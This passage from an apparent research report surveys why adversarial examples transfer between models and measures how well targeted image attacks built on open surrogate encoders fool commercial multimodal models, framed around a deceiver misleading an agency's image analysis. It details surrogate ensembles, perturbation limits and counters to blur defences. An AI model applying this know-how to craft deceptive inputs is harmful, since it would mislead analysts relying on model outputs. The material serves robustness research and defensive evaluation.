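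If fragile features are in the data, two teams that collect similar photographs will train models that rely on similar fragile features, and a change that exploits those features will fool both models. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on mislabelled images made with one standard network. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the standard network's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but the result fits the explanation. They acknowledge that the explanation cannot cover every case, since Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. Models could learn nothing from these examples, and the examples did not transfer to other models.

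### Where the explanations conflict

The simple linear account predicts transfer poorly for larger models. Liu and colleagues compared five networks trained on ImageNet and found that the cosines between their gradients were close to 0, so the formula predicts little transfer. Yet the other networks correctly classified only 5 to 39 percent of the untargeted adversarial examples made on one network. Random noise reduced accuracy far less.

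Part of the answer may be that "close to 0" is a loose description in so many dimensions. A cosine of 0.03 seems negligible, but it is ten times what chance would produce. More importantly, a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that they are linear near the picture. Liu and colleagues mapped the area further out and found that the boundaries of all five networks lay close together, which agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues measured on digits. Gradient alignment is therefore a good guide to transfer for small or smooth models, the condition Demontis and colleagues attach to it, but a poor guide for large ones.

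Tramèr's account describes transfer in terms of close boundaries, and the account based on features explains why the boundaries are close, which is that models learn similar features. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case where transfer fails. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, to tell 3s from 7s. Adversarial examples transferred between the two more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in the training images so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The quadratic model could now separate the digits perfectly by multiplying the two pixels, which the linear model could not do. Both models were still highly accurate and easy to fool, but adversarial examples no longer transferred between them. An agency whose sensors record something that no public dataset contains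 might get similar protection, though the researchers altered their data to get this effect and left open whether any real data behaves this way.

Recent work suggests that transfer does not depend on fragile features alone. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates than standard ones, although they have learned to ignore many fragile features. Standard models reacted to small, localised patterns that were often peculiar to one model, while adversarially trained models relied on larger, more meaningful parts of the image. Other models rely on those parts too, so changes to them transferred better. This fits the argument in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), an earlier reply to Ilyas and colleagues, that fragile features draw on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. A developer who publishes an adversarially trained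 model may therefore be giving attackers a better surrogate.

There is still no agreed theory of why these inputs transfer between models. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) called the reasons unknown, and in late 2025 *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* was still citing model complexity and alignment with the weights.

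### Shared encoders and shared data

All of these accounts predict more transfer between models that share parts or training data. The clearest case is a shared encoder, the part of a model that turns an image or text into numbers that the rest of the model uses. Suppose an agency and a deceiver both download the same encoder, leave it unchanged, and each train a small classifier on its output. If the deceiver finds a change that makes the encoder's output for a bomber resemble its output for an empty runway, both classifiers receive the misleading numbers, and the agency's private labels do little to protect its classifier.

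Sharing an encoder also makes two models' gradients more similar. Each model's gradient with respect to the image is its classifier's gradient carried back through the encoder. If the encoder reduces 150,000 pixel values to 1,000 numbers, both models' gradients must lie in the same 1,000-dimensional subspace. Even if the classifiers had nothing in common, the gradients would typically have a cosine of roughly 0.03, about ten times the figure for unrelated directions among all the pixels. The cosine should be much higher for classifiers with related tasks. Fine-tuning the encoder itself weakens this argument, because the two encoders are then no longer identical.

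*Defense That Attacks* reports strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same network design, and attributes it to similar feature extractors. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found no such family effect among three versions of ResNet, a common design. However, the differences they measured came to a few images out of 100, and the three networks did not share weights.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It found that transfer depended strongly on how the surrogate and target were related, but the relation that mattered most varied by attack. For one attack it was a shared backbone (the main network inside the detector), and for another it was shared pretraining and training data. According to the study, a low success rate may reflect a badly matched surrogate rather than a robust target. If an agency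 tests its model with adversarial examples from one unrelated surrogate and sees few failures, it has learned little about how the model would perform against an adversary with a more closely related one.

### Why a chosen answer is harder to transfer

Liu and colleagues also made targeted adversarial examples, each meant to make a network give an image a chosen label far from the true one. Every example produced its chosen label on the network used to make it, but only 0 to 4 percent did so on the other four networks.

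An untargeted attack only has to push the true label out of first place, and any of the 999 other labels in ImageNet may replace it. A targeted attack has to put one particular label ahead of all the others, so the change has to line up with the target model in many respects at once. The geometry also makes targeted attacks harder. Liu and colleagues varied a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one of them a gradient. However far they went, no network gave more than 21 different labels, so about 98 percent of labels never appeared. Close to the original photograph, the networks tended to agree even on the wrong label, and the three ResNets all changed first to "orange". Further out, their labels diverged. A targeted attack usually has to change the image more, which takes it into the region where models disagree.

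A deceiver can partly get around this by using several surrogates. When Liu and colleagues made each image fool four networks together, a fifth, unseen network gave the attacker's chosen label to 11 to 46 percent of the images. Images made the same way to cause any wrong label left the unseen network at most 6 percent accurate. An image that fools four models at once is more likely to exploit what they have in common than the quirks of any one of them. Those networks are a decade old, and the results don't establish how well the method works against today's commercial products.

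The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears for models that give only two answers, as the 2020 cyber security survey points out. If a detector can answer only "real" or "fake", any error on a fake recording is the one the forger wants. Getting past the detector is therefore an untargeted problem, even though the forger wants to make someone believe something specific.

### Language models that share mistakes

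Models can also share errors that nobody has engineered. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

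Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design, so the best products from rival companies may be less independent than they seem. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

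The chance figures are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If a wrong option looks right to almost any reader, two unrelated models will both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models in the comparison to estimate how often two wrong answers would coincide on each question. The correction matters more to someone who wants to know whether two models have a common origin than to a forger, for whom a falsehood that fools every model is ideal.

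The 60 percent figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong. It is not a transfer rate, because a forger who has fooled his surrogate does not know whether the target will be fooled at all. If the target answers half of the surrogate's failed questions correctly and shares the surrogate's answer on 60 percent of the rest, the forger succeeds 30 percent of the time. Exam questions are also very different from forged orders. The figures suggest only that a story which deceives one good language model has a better than chance prospect of deceiving another, and that the forger can look for such a story without model weights or mathematics.

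Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall together exactly. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When models err in the same direction, consulting several adds little, so an analyst who asked all three whether a troop build-up meant an invasion could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

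Taking a majority vote among models does not necessarily prevent shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Some of that gap must come from letting weaker models vote. But at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. An agency that has someone check the dissenting answers would catch errors that a vote would miss, but the checking would take up analysts' time that the software was meant to save.

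## How often do such attacks work on today's commercial models?

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how well attacks transfer to commercial products such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. They altered photographs using only open models, then asked the commercial products what the photographs showed. With the best methods of 2026, the products described the picture roughly as the attacker wanted in 45 to 93 percent of cases. One of these methods succeeded in 18 to 54 percent of cases under a stricter standard, and most of that difference comes from how the researchers scored the answers.

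### How the tests work

Every attack in these tests is targeted. The researchers start with two unrelated photographs, an original and a goal, and try to alter the original so that a person still sees it but the model reports the content of the goal. If the original shows a dog and the goal shows a clock tower, the attack succeeds when the model describes a clock tower.

The researchers run both photographs through one or more open encoders. They compute a slight change to the original's pixels that would bring the encoders' outputs for the two photographs closer together, make that change, and repeat, usually 300 times. Then they ask the commercial product to describe the finished image and, separately, the goal photograph. A language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5. The researchers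 don't use the product until the image is finished, so they are in much the same position as a deceiver rehearsing at home.

They also limit how much the image may change. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and usually no value may change by more than 16, about 6 percent of the range.

### One attack at five thresholds

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) contains the most detailed figures. MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text. The team used 1,000 pairs of photographs and five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone; and InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model. They kept to the usual limit of 16 and asked each product for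 one sentence of at most 20 words.

PRAF-Attack first matches a coarse, blocky version of the goal photograph and then sharper ones. It also matches what the encoders compute at intermediate stages, whereas earlier attacks matched only the final output. In a trial on 100 pairs, leaving out the intermediate stages cut the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69 to 36 percent.

The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 images that succeeded on each closed model as the threshold rises.

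| Target model | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 29.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

When the threshold for success rises from 0.5 to 0.8, more than half of the successful attacks on GPT-4o still count, but fewer than a third of those on GPT-5.4 do. The 0.5 figures alone therefore understate how much harder GPT-5.4 is to fool precisely.

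The judge is instructed to give scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject seen from a different perspective or with details missing, and from 0.8 to 0.9 for the same subject with highly related descriptions. If the goal photograph shows three transport aircraft on a snowy runway, "planes at an airport" might well pass a threshold of 0.5 and fail one of 0.8. That description could be enough for a deceiver who wants to waste an analyst's time, but not for one who wants to fake the arrival of a particular unit. Even 0.8 may be too lenient for the second deceiver, because the judge is instructed not to penalise small differences in detail, which may include the number and type of aircraft.

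Older attacks did much worse under strict scoring, which counts only scores above 0.8 as successes. COA and AnyAttack, both from 2025, succeeded on at most 0.1 percent of images against any closed model. M-Attack, also from 2025, succeeded on 22 percent against GPT-4o but only 2 percent against GPT-5.4. MPCAttack, a 2026 method that uses the same five surrogates as PRAF-Attack, reached 38 percent against GPT-4o and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. In little more than a year of published work, the strict success rate against the same model, GPT-5.4, rose from about 2 to 18 percent.

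The attack also takes little compute. Wang and colleagues needed about 109 seconds per image on one data-centre graphics card, or roughly 30 hours for a thousand images.

### Do other groups get the same results?

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also used 1,000 pairs and the limit of 16, but only three surrogates, all versions of CLIP. Their method, FRA-Attack, filters out the fine-grained part of the surrogates' gradients, on the theory that this part mostly reflects quirks of each surrogate. They tested it on 15 target models, nine of them closed, and counted three of the nine separately because those three had extended reasoning switched on.

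Two papers followed in autumn 2026. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called O-Attack on 24 models, using the same three CLIP surrogates. O-Attack uses the two photographs and written captions of them, and draws on several of the surrogates' later layers. It succeeded on 77 percent of images on average across ten models that the paper calls frontier commercial models, though the paper also describes some of the ten, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, as open-weight.

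The success rates above 0.5 on broadly comparable closed models were as follows.

| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | 5 | 61% | 69% | 70% (3.1) |
| FRA-Attack | 3 | 45% | 77% (Opus), 73% (Sonnet) | 51% (3 Flash) |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77% | 82% | 81% (3.1) |

FRA-Attack also succeeded much less often as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.7, it succeeded on 27 percent of images against GPT-5.4 and 59 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. At 0.9, the rates were 4 and 12 percent.

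Small differences between the rows mean little, because the groups get different results even when they run the same attack. All three ran M-Attack-V2, an improved version of M-Attack, for comparison. On GPT-5.4 it scored 37 percent for Wang's team, 38 for Yuan's and 47 for Nie's. On Gemini 3.1 it scored 44 percent for Wang's team and 67 for Nie's. With 1,000 pairs, chance accounts for only about three points either way, so the rest must come from differences in set-up, such as the exact model version, the prompt and the judge.

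The gap between the two studies was even larger for AdvDiffVLM, an attack that uses an image generator. Wang and colleagues reported a 30 percent success rate on Claude 4.6, while Yuan and colleagues reported 0 to 1 percent. Wang's team ran the attack with its own settings and saw blemishes in the images it produced. Yuan's team held every attack to the common limit on pixel changes and tested this one on only 100 pairs.

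*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that outside attackers don't know how the target system prepares a picture before processing it. The paper's method, IAU-FOA, copies the image at five brightness levels, randomly shifts the colours of each copy, and looks for one change that works on all of them. The set-up is otherwise familiar, with PRAF-Attack's five surrogates, 1,000 images and the limit of 16. The closed targets include newer products such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the team reports that IAU-FOA outperforms earlier attacks on both open and closed models.

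Letting the model reason for longer before it answers does not protect it. FRA-Attack's success rate was 45 percent on GPT-5.4 and 46 percent on the reasoning version, and the rates for Claude and Gemini also barely changed. Nie and colleagues found that a high reasoning setting on GPT-5.5 raised O-Attack's rate from 64 to 70 percent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack distorts what the model sees before any reasoning begins. If the encoder represents an image of a dog as a market scene, more reasoning will not recover the dog.

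### Can the scores be trusted?

The risk that the judge finds similarities between any two descriptions hardly matters for most models at the usual threshold of 0.5. COA used the same sort of random pairs and scored zero on all six closed models in Wang's test, so unrelated photographs seldom pass by accident. The problem is larger at 0.3. Four weak attacks in Yuan's study scored 0 or 1 percent on the closed models at 0.5 but up to 9 percent at 0.3.

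Success rates on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, can be misleading. The same four attacks failed almost completely on every other model but scored 9 to 16 percent on Gemma 3, and 4 to 10 percent even when only scores above 0.9 counted. A good explanation is that Gemma gave some pairs of pictures the same vague or evasive answer, which the judge then counted as a match. Whatever the cause, part of FRA-Attack's 28 percent on Gemma 3 probably did not result from the attack. A fair test would score the unaltered originals the same way and subtract their success rate.

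Yuan and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on a similarity score. They had a language model pick up to three nouns from the description of the goal photograph and looked for them in the description of the altered image. On GPT-5.4, at least one noun appeared for 73 percent of images and all of them for 20 percent. The corresponding rates were 92 and 28 percent on Claude Opus 4.6, and 83 and 21 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. The rates for matching all the nouns are close to those Wang and colleagues obtained with a different attack when counting only similarity scores above 0.8. This is some reason to think that such attacks work about a fifth to a third of the time on recent models when the content has to be right.

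All these scores understate how often an attack would succeed in hiding an object, because the test counts a description that matches neither photograph as a failure, even though the object would be hidden.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. They took photographs from a standard set of pictures with questions, altered them with O-Attack, and asked six products the original questions. Average accuracy fell from 61 to 16 percent. Claude 4.6 reached only 45 percent on the unaltered photographs under this scoring, but the drop was large for all six products. This suggests that it is still easier to make a product wrong about a picture than to make it report something the attacker chose in advance.

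### One surrogate or several

Much of this success depends on attacking several surrogates at once. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their test with one CLIP encoder instead of three, FRA-Attack's success rate fell from 45 to 6 percent on GPT-5.4, from 77 to 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51 to 14 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. M-Attack succeeded 23 to 49 percent of the time on these models with three surrogates, but only 1 or 2 percent with one. The benefit of using several surrogates, which Liu and colleagues found in 2016, therefore extends to today's commercial products.

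The surrogates can be small and can come from a different developer than the target. All three CLIP encoders are free to download. If an image prepared on one model fails on a second, the deceiver has learned little about his chances, because the same effort spread over three models might have succeeded.

Using more varied surrogates also helps. Wang and colleagues gave three rival attacks the two extra surrogates, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, and tested them on six open models. M-Attack gained between 8 and 11 points on five of them and 23 points on the sixth, InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same family as InternVL3-1B. The other two attacks also gained most on that model.

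This would be expected if one could learn something about a big model from a small public model in the same family. But the evidence is mixed, since InternVL3.5-14B, from the family's next generation, gained no more than unrelated models did. A shared family name is therefore weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than one might hope, perhaps because developers change the encoder or its training between generations.

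Attacks can transfer between models with different encoders, though the success rate changes. FRA-Attack used only CLIP surrogates, and Yuan's open targets included models built on two other encoder types, AIMv2 and SigLIP. FRA-Attack succeeded on 87 percent of images with GLM-4.6V, 78 to 81 percent with two sizes of Qwen3-VL, 69 percent with Kimi K2.5 and 57 percent with Llama 3.2, but only 28 percent with Gemma 3. An agency could gain some protection by choosing a model with an unusual encoder, but how much would depend on which surrogates the deceiver uses.

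### From photographs to intelligence

These tests used ordinary pictures. The originals come from a 2017 competition, and the goal photographs come from a collection of everyday scenes with clock towers, fire hydrants, kites and skiers. Yuan's and Jia's teams shrank the originals to 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a satellite image. Commercial models are also trained on huge numbers of everyday photographs, so we can't infer from these results how well an attack would work on a radar image of a harbour.

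Documents are a clearer gap in the evidence. Wang and colleagues report that PRAF-Attack struggles when the goal photograph contains dense text and the original has strong contrasting textures. Yuan and colleagues did not design FRA-Attack for text-heavy screenshots or line drawings. These numbers are therefore little evidence that a forger could make software read a scanned order as saying something else.

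The researchers, however, matched each original with a goal photograph at random, so an attack might have to turn a dog into a harbour. A deceiver would choose his own pair, perhaps an occupied runway and the same runway empty, and could also test his images on spare open models and discard those that fail. Both steps should raise his success rate above the published averages, though these tests do not measure by how much.

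The researchers also delivered exact files, whereas collected images often arrive compressed or cropped. Those changes may weaken the attacks less than one would expect. In a test by Yuan and colleagues on 100 pairs, FRA-Attack succeeded 80 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 48 percent on GPT-5.4 and 55 percent on Gemini 3 Flash after JPEG compression, about the same as without it. Cropping away the edges did not reduce the rates either, but a mild blur cut them to 29, 3 and 22 percent. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression had a larger effect on four open models, lowering PRAF-Attack's average from 89 to 70 percent. DiffPure, a method that adds noise to a picture and has an image generator clean it up, lowered the average to 43 percent.

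An agency could therefore run a first pass on blurred copies of incoming images and compare the answers with those for the originals, though blurring loses some fine detail. A deceiver who learned of this defence could weaken it by including blur in his rehearsal, much as Jia and colleagues include changes of brightness. Printing an image and photographing it again weakens the attack much more than blurring does.

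Attacks also succeed less often when they change the image less. Wang's image-quality figures imply that a typical pixel value moved by about 10 steps out of 255, which would probably show as faint mottling in a clear sky. When Yuan and colleagues halved the limit on pixel changes to 8, FRA-Attack's average success rate on three closed models fell from 60 to 28 percent, and at 4 it was 4 percent. O-Attack did better at a limit of 8, averaging 48 percent on six products. A deceiver who expects people to look closely at the picture has to accept a lower success rate or use a better method.

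Published rates also somewhat overstate what an attacker can expect, because each team reports its best method and may have adjusted it using the targets' answers. Yuan and colleagues chose the strength of their filter by trying six settings on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best setting averaged 69 percent and the worst 54 percent, which was lower than the 63 percent without any filter. A deceiver can tune his attack in the same way if the agency runs the public product, but otherwise he has to choose the setting without testing it on the agency's model. Other teams can also measure lower rates than the original paper reported. The team that introduced M-Attack in 2025 claimed a success rate of over 90 percent against GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models in its paper's title, but Wang and colleagues measured 68 percent on GPT-4o.

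Success rates also change when a company replaces its model. PRAF-Attack did worse on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o and worse on Gemini 3.1 than on Gemini 2.5, but better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. An agency therefore cannot assume that the next version will be safer, and a deceiver would need to retest old images after an upgrade.

The value of a given success rate to a deceiver depends on how many items he sends. Suppose an agency uses GPT-5.4 to caption a million collected photographs so that analysts can search the captions. If a deceiver plants 1,000 altered images and 18 percent succeed, about 180 enter the database under roughly the description he chose. Many of the rest will have partly wrong captions, which also helps him if he wants to bury real sightings. A person would see through the altered images at once, but that makes little difference because nobody opens most of them.

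Relying on a single vital forgery is much riskier. It has only an 18 percent chance of success. Analysts will also look at an important picture themselves, and the trick has no effect on people. If five versions each had an independent 18 percent chance, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one worked. The real chance is probably lower, because when one version fails to disguise an image, the others often will too. Five near-identical photographs with contradictory captions would also give an analyst good reason to look more closely.

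## What can an attacker do who knows only the training data?

The attacks on GPT, Gemini and Claude worked even though the researchers did not know what data the companies had trained them on. Their surrogates, however, had learned from the same sort of everyday web pictures. If an agency trains its own launcher detector on its own images, a deceiver has no copy of the detector, no public counterpart to it and no way to query it. He may still know or guess what kind of pictures it learned from, because some military datasets are public and launchers look much the same in anyone's photographs. He can then train a surrogate on the same pictures, or on similar ones that he collects himself.

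### RAND's five attackers

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of inside knowledge helps an attacker. Their target was a small, three-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 73 percent accuracy. Publicly available models do much better, but the team had to train many models and chose one that was quick to train.

Every attacker used the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It calculates the gradient once and shifts every pixel value by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. The attacker who had the target's weights cut its accuracy by 65 percentage points. Even the attacker who knew both the training data and the model's design did not know the random numbers that training started from. Whenever an attacker lacked a fact, the team assumed he guessed it wrong.

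Knowing the training data raised the damage from 55 points to 57 for an attacker who knew nothing else, and from 58 to 63 for one who already knew the design. The team tested 10,000 altered pictures per attack, so the choice of pictures would shift the results by less than a point either way. But results also vary between training runs, and the team didn't report by how much. The one-point gap between knowing only the data (57) and knowing only the design (58) is therefore no reason to guard one more closely than the other.

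The experiment could show little benefit from extra knowledge, because even the worst-informed attacker cut the target's accuracy to 18 percent, and blind guessing scores 10 percent. The same knowledge could help far more against a target that resists uninformed attacks. The wrong guess about the target's design was also only slightly off, a network of the same type at half the size. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that an outsider who collects their own would train almost the same model.

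They tested that suspicion by blurring the uninformed attacker's training pictures, and he lost only 2 points. But a blurred truck keeps its outline and colours, so this is weak evidence about an attacker who has only optical photographs and is attacking a radar model. The experiment also doesn't measure how much protection an agency would gain by hiding its own data.

### Pictures from another source

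Earlier work reviewed in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* found that attacks can transfer between models trained on different datasets. Most tests, though, gave the attacker the target's own data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues noticed this problem in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) when they tried to test large companies' commercial models and did not know what data to train a surrogate on.

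DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance (how many training examples each category has). The team's surrogates and targets could differ in any of these. The team collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google for each of three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They varied the balance from 50/50 to 20/80 and used three network designs, which gave 72 models. They then ran almost 13,000 tests, using seven computed attacks and six simple alterations, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square.

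The model's design mattered most. Computed attacks did much better when surrogate and target had the same design, even if their training pictures came from different search engines, and often failed almost completely when the designs differed. The source of the pictures had a smaller effect that depended on the task. It hardly changed the success rates for cats and dogs. For men and women, attacks prepared on Bing pictures did better against Google-trained models than attacks prepared on Google pictures did against Bing-trained models, but the Google-trained models were less accurate to begin with.

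This seems to contradict RAND, where a wrong guess about the design made little difference. The likely reason is that Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, while the RAND team trained its own from scratch. Two fine-tuned models with the same design probably also started from the same public weights, so part of the apparent benefit of knowing the design may come from having those weights. If so, an agency that fine-tunes a well-known network on secret pictures helps an attacker more by naming the network than by describing the pictures.

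Transfer also depended on how hard the task was. Attacks transferred poorly when the models had to tell bicycles from motorbikes, which they did almost perfectly, and best when the models had to tell men from women, where they made more mistakes. This is worrying for intelligence work, where a model often has to make finer distinctions from worse pictures.

The simple alterations beat the computed attacks in 24 to 30 percent of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the attacker's model and the target had different designs. Of the simple alterations, the black square worked best, but it also changed the picture most. A deceiver who can't find out the target's design may do as well with a crude cover as with a computed pattern. The team also let the computed attacks change pictures considerably, accepting similarity scores as low as 0.4, where 1 means identical. These success rates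 would therefore overstate what a deceiver could achieve who also has to get past a human analyst.

### Partly shared pictures and categories

A deceiver usually doesn't know how much of his data the target shares, or which categories the target uses. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) studies such an attacker. He can send altered inputs but never sees a response, and he has one chance, because a failure would alert the defender. Someone trying to deceive an intelligence agency is in a similar position.

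The team trained pairs of models, a surrogate and a target of the same design, each on half of a standard dataset. They varied how many categories and individual pictures the two halves shared, from none of the pictures to all of them. For each combination, they made adversarial examples on the surrogate and measured how far the target's accuracy fell.

The table shows, for each dataset, the correlation between overlap and success, which one would expect to be positive. A value near 1 means success rose steadily with overlap, and a negative value means success tended to fall as overlap increased.

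| Dataset | Overlap in categories | Overlap in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 categories) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 categories) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, attackers who shared more training pictures with the target tended to do worse. On CIFAR-100, a very similar collection with more categories, sharing pictures helped attackers but sharing categories hurt them. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for these reversals. Shared pictures clearly helped in the two larger collections, which resemble real applications more closely, so the table doesn't show that knowing the training data is useless.

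On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the results also varied more from run to run when surrogate and target shared few categories. This matters to an attacker with only one attempt. Suppose he needs a success rate of at least 35 percent and expects 45 on average. If results typically vary by 3 points around that average, he will almost certainly reach 35 percent. If they vary by 15 points, he will miss it about one time in four.

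Richards and colleagues then changed the attack so that it did not depend on any particular category. At each step they hid a random selection of the surrogate's categories, calculated the change to the picture, and averaged the result over 100 selections. With this change, the number of categories the surrogate shared with the target hardly affected success, while sharing more training pictures reliably helped. To avoid overestimating his success, a deceiver can train a stand-in target as well as a surrogate, give them few categories and no pictures in common, and treat the success rate between them as the least he should expect.

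How reliable that minimum is depends on how closely the pretend target resembles the real one. In these experiments, even the models that shared no training pictures were trained on pictures from the same collection and had the same design. The changes to the pictures were also large enough for a person to see at a glance. A pixel value could move by up to 30 percent of its range, nearly five times the limit in the tests on commercial products.

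### No categories in common

An attacker might succeed even when the surrogate has no category for the label he wants the target to output. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?* They sorted part of ImageNet into 30 broad categories, then trained the surrogates on 15 and the targets on the other 15. For example, the surrogates had a category for lizards, while the targets had one for snakes.

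To make a target report a snake, the team altered a picture so that the surrogates' internal features for it resembled those of a lizard. They chose stand-in categories by showing the targets ordinary pictures from the surrogates' categories and recording the answers. If a target tended to call lizards snakes, "lizard" was a promising category for getting it to answer "snake". No pixel value changed by more than 16 out of 255, the usual limit in the later tests on commercial products.

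Of the 11 most promising pairs, four produced the chosen answer more than half the time, averaged over six targets. Aiming at "spaniel" made the targets report another kind of dog in 69 percent of cases, aiming at "small vehicle" produced "large vehicle" in 65 percent, and aiming at "lizard" produced "snake" in 57 percent. But aiming at "boat" produced "large vehicle" in only 2 percent, and "spider" produced "beetle" in 6 percent, although the targets' answers to ordinary pictures had suggested a connection in both cases. In a harder split, where the two sides had less in common, the best pair reached 45 percent. Causing any error was much easier than choosing the answer, and in nine of the 11 pairs the targets misclassified roughly 60 percent or more of the pictures.

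The team also attacked models that recognise places, using surrogates trained on ImageNet, which mostly contains objects. A mountain tent stood in for a campsite in 60 percent of cases, and a coral reef for the deep ocean in 37 percent. A vehicle specialist could presumably find similar stand-ins for a launcher, such as a heavy crane or a tanker lorry, but nobody can infer the success rate from experiments with images of dogs and snakes.

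The method needs some answers from the target, which an intelligence agency would not give, but this may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. The links between categories hardly changed when the team swapped one target design for another, and most were ones a person would guess. A deceiver could therefore estimate them on any model trained on data like the agency's, which makes knowing the data more useful for this kind of attack than knowing the design.

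### Deepfake detectors in 2026

The French defence company Thales has applied the DUMB scheme to software that spots faked faces. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and manipulated face videos. They tried three attacks, changing each pixel value by at most 9 out of 255.

The strongest attack succeeded on 99.6 percent of images when the attacker had the detector itself, and on 89.8 percent when the attacker had a differently designed detector trained on the same videos. The other two attacks dropped further, from 72 to 57 percent and from 86 to 60 percent. An attacker who knew the training data but guessed the wrong design therefore kept 70 to 90 percent of the original success rate. This loss is smaller than in the earlier DUMB tests, and all five detectors had learned to look for traces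 of forgery in the same four types of fake.

Serrano and colleagues also report success rates of 46 to 67 percent "across datasets" and conclude that attackers don't need the defender's data, but their test does not support this. For these figures they altered faces from a different dataset, Celeb-DF, but they had trained every surrogate and target on FaceForensics++, so the attacker still knew the training data. The detectors were also much worse on Celeb-DF before the attack, and the success rate counts every altered image that a detector misjudged, so it probably includes mistakes the detectors would have made anyway.

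Their results do show that unfamiliar data is a problem for defenders too. When they trained the detectors on adversarial examples from all three attacks and all five designs, transferred attacks on FaceForensics++ images succeeded 6 percent of the time, down from 69. On Celeb-DF faces, the rate was 57 percent, compared with 56 before. Richards and colleagues likewise found that hardening their models this way could make the target up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack when surrogate and target had few categories in common. An agency that hardens its model against attacks on its own pictures may therefore still be vulnerable to a deceiver who uses different ones.

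### Public pictures of military targets

None of these experiments used satellite or radar images, but outsiders can get both. The table lists public collections that Zhang and colleagues used in other parts of their study.

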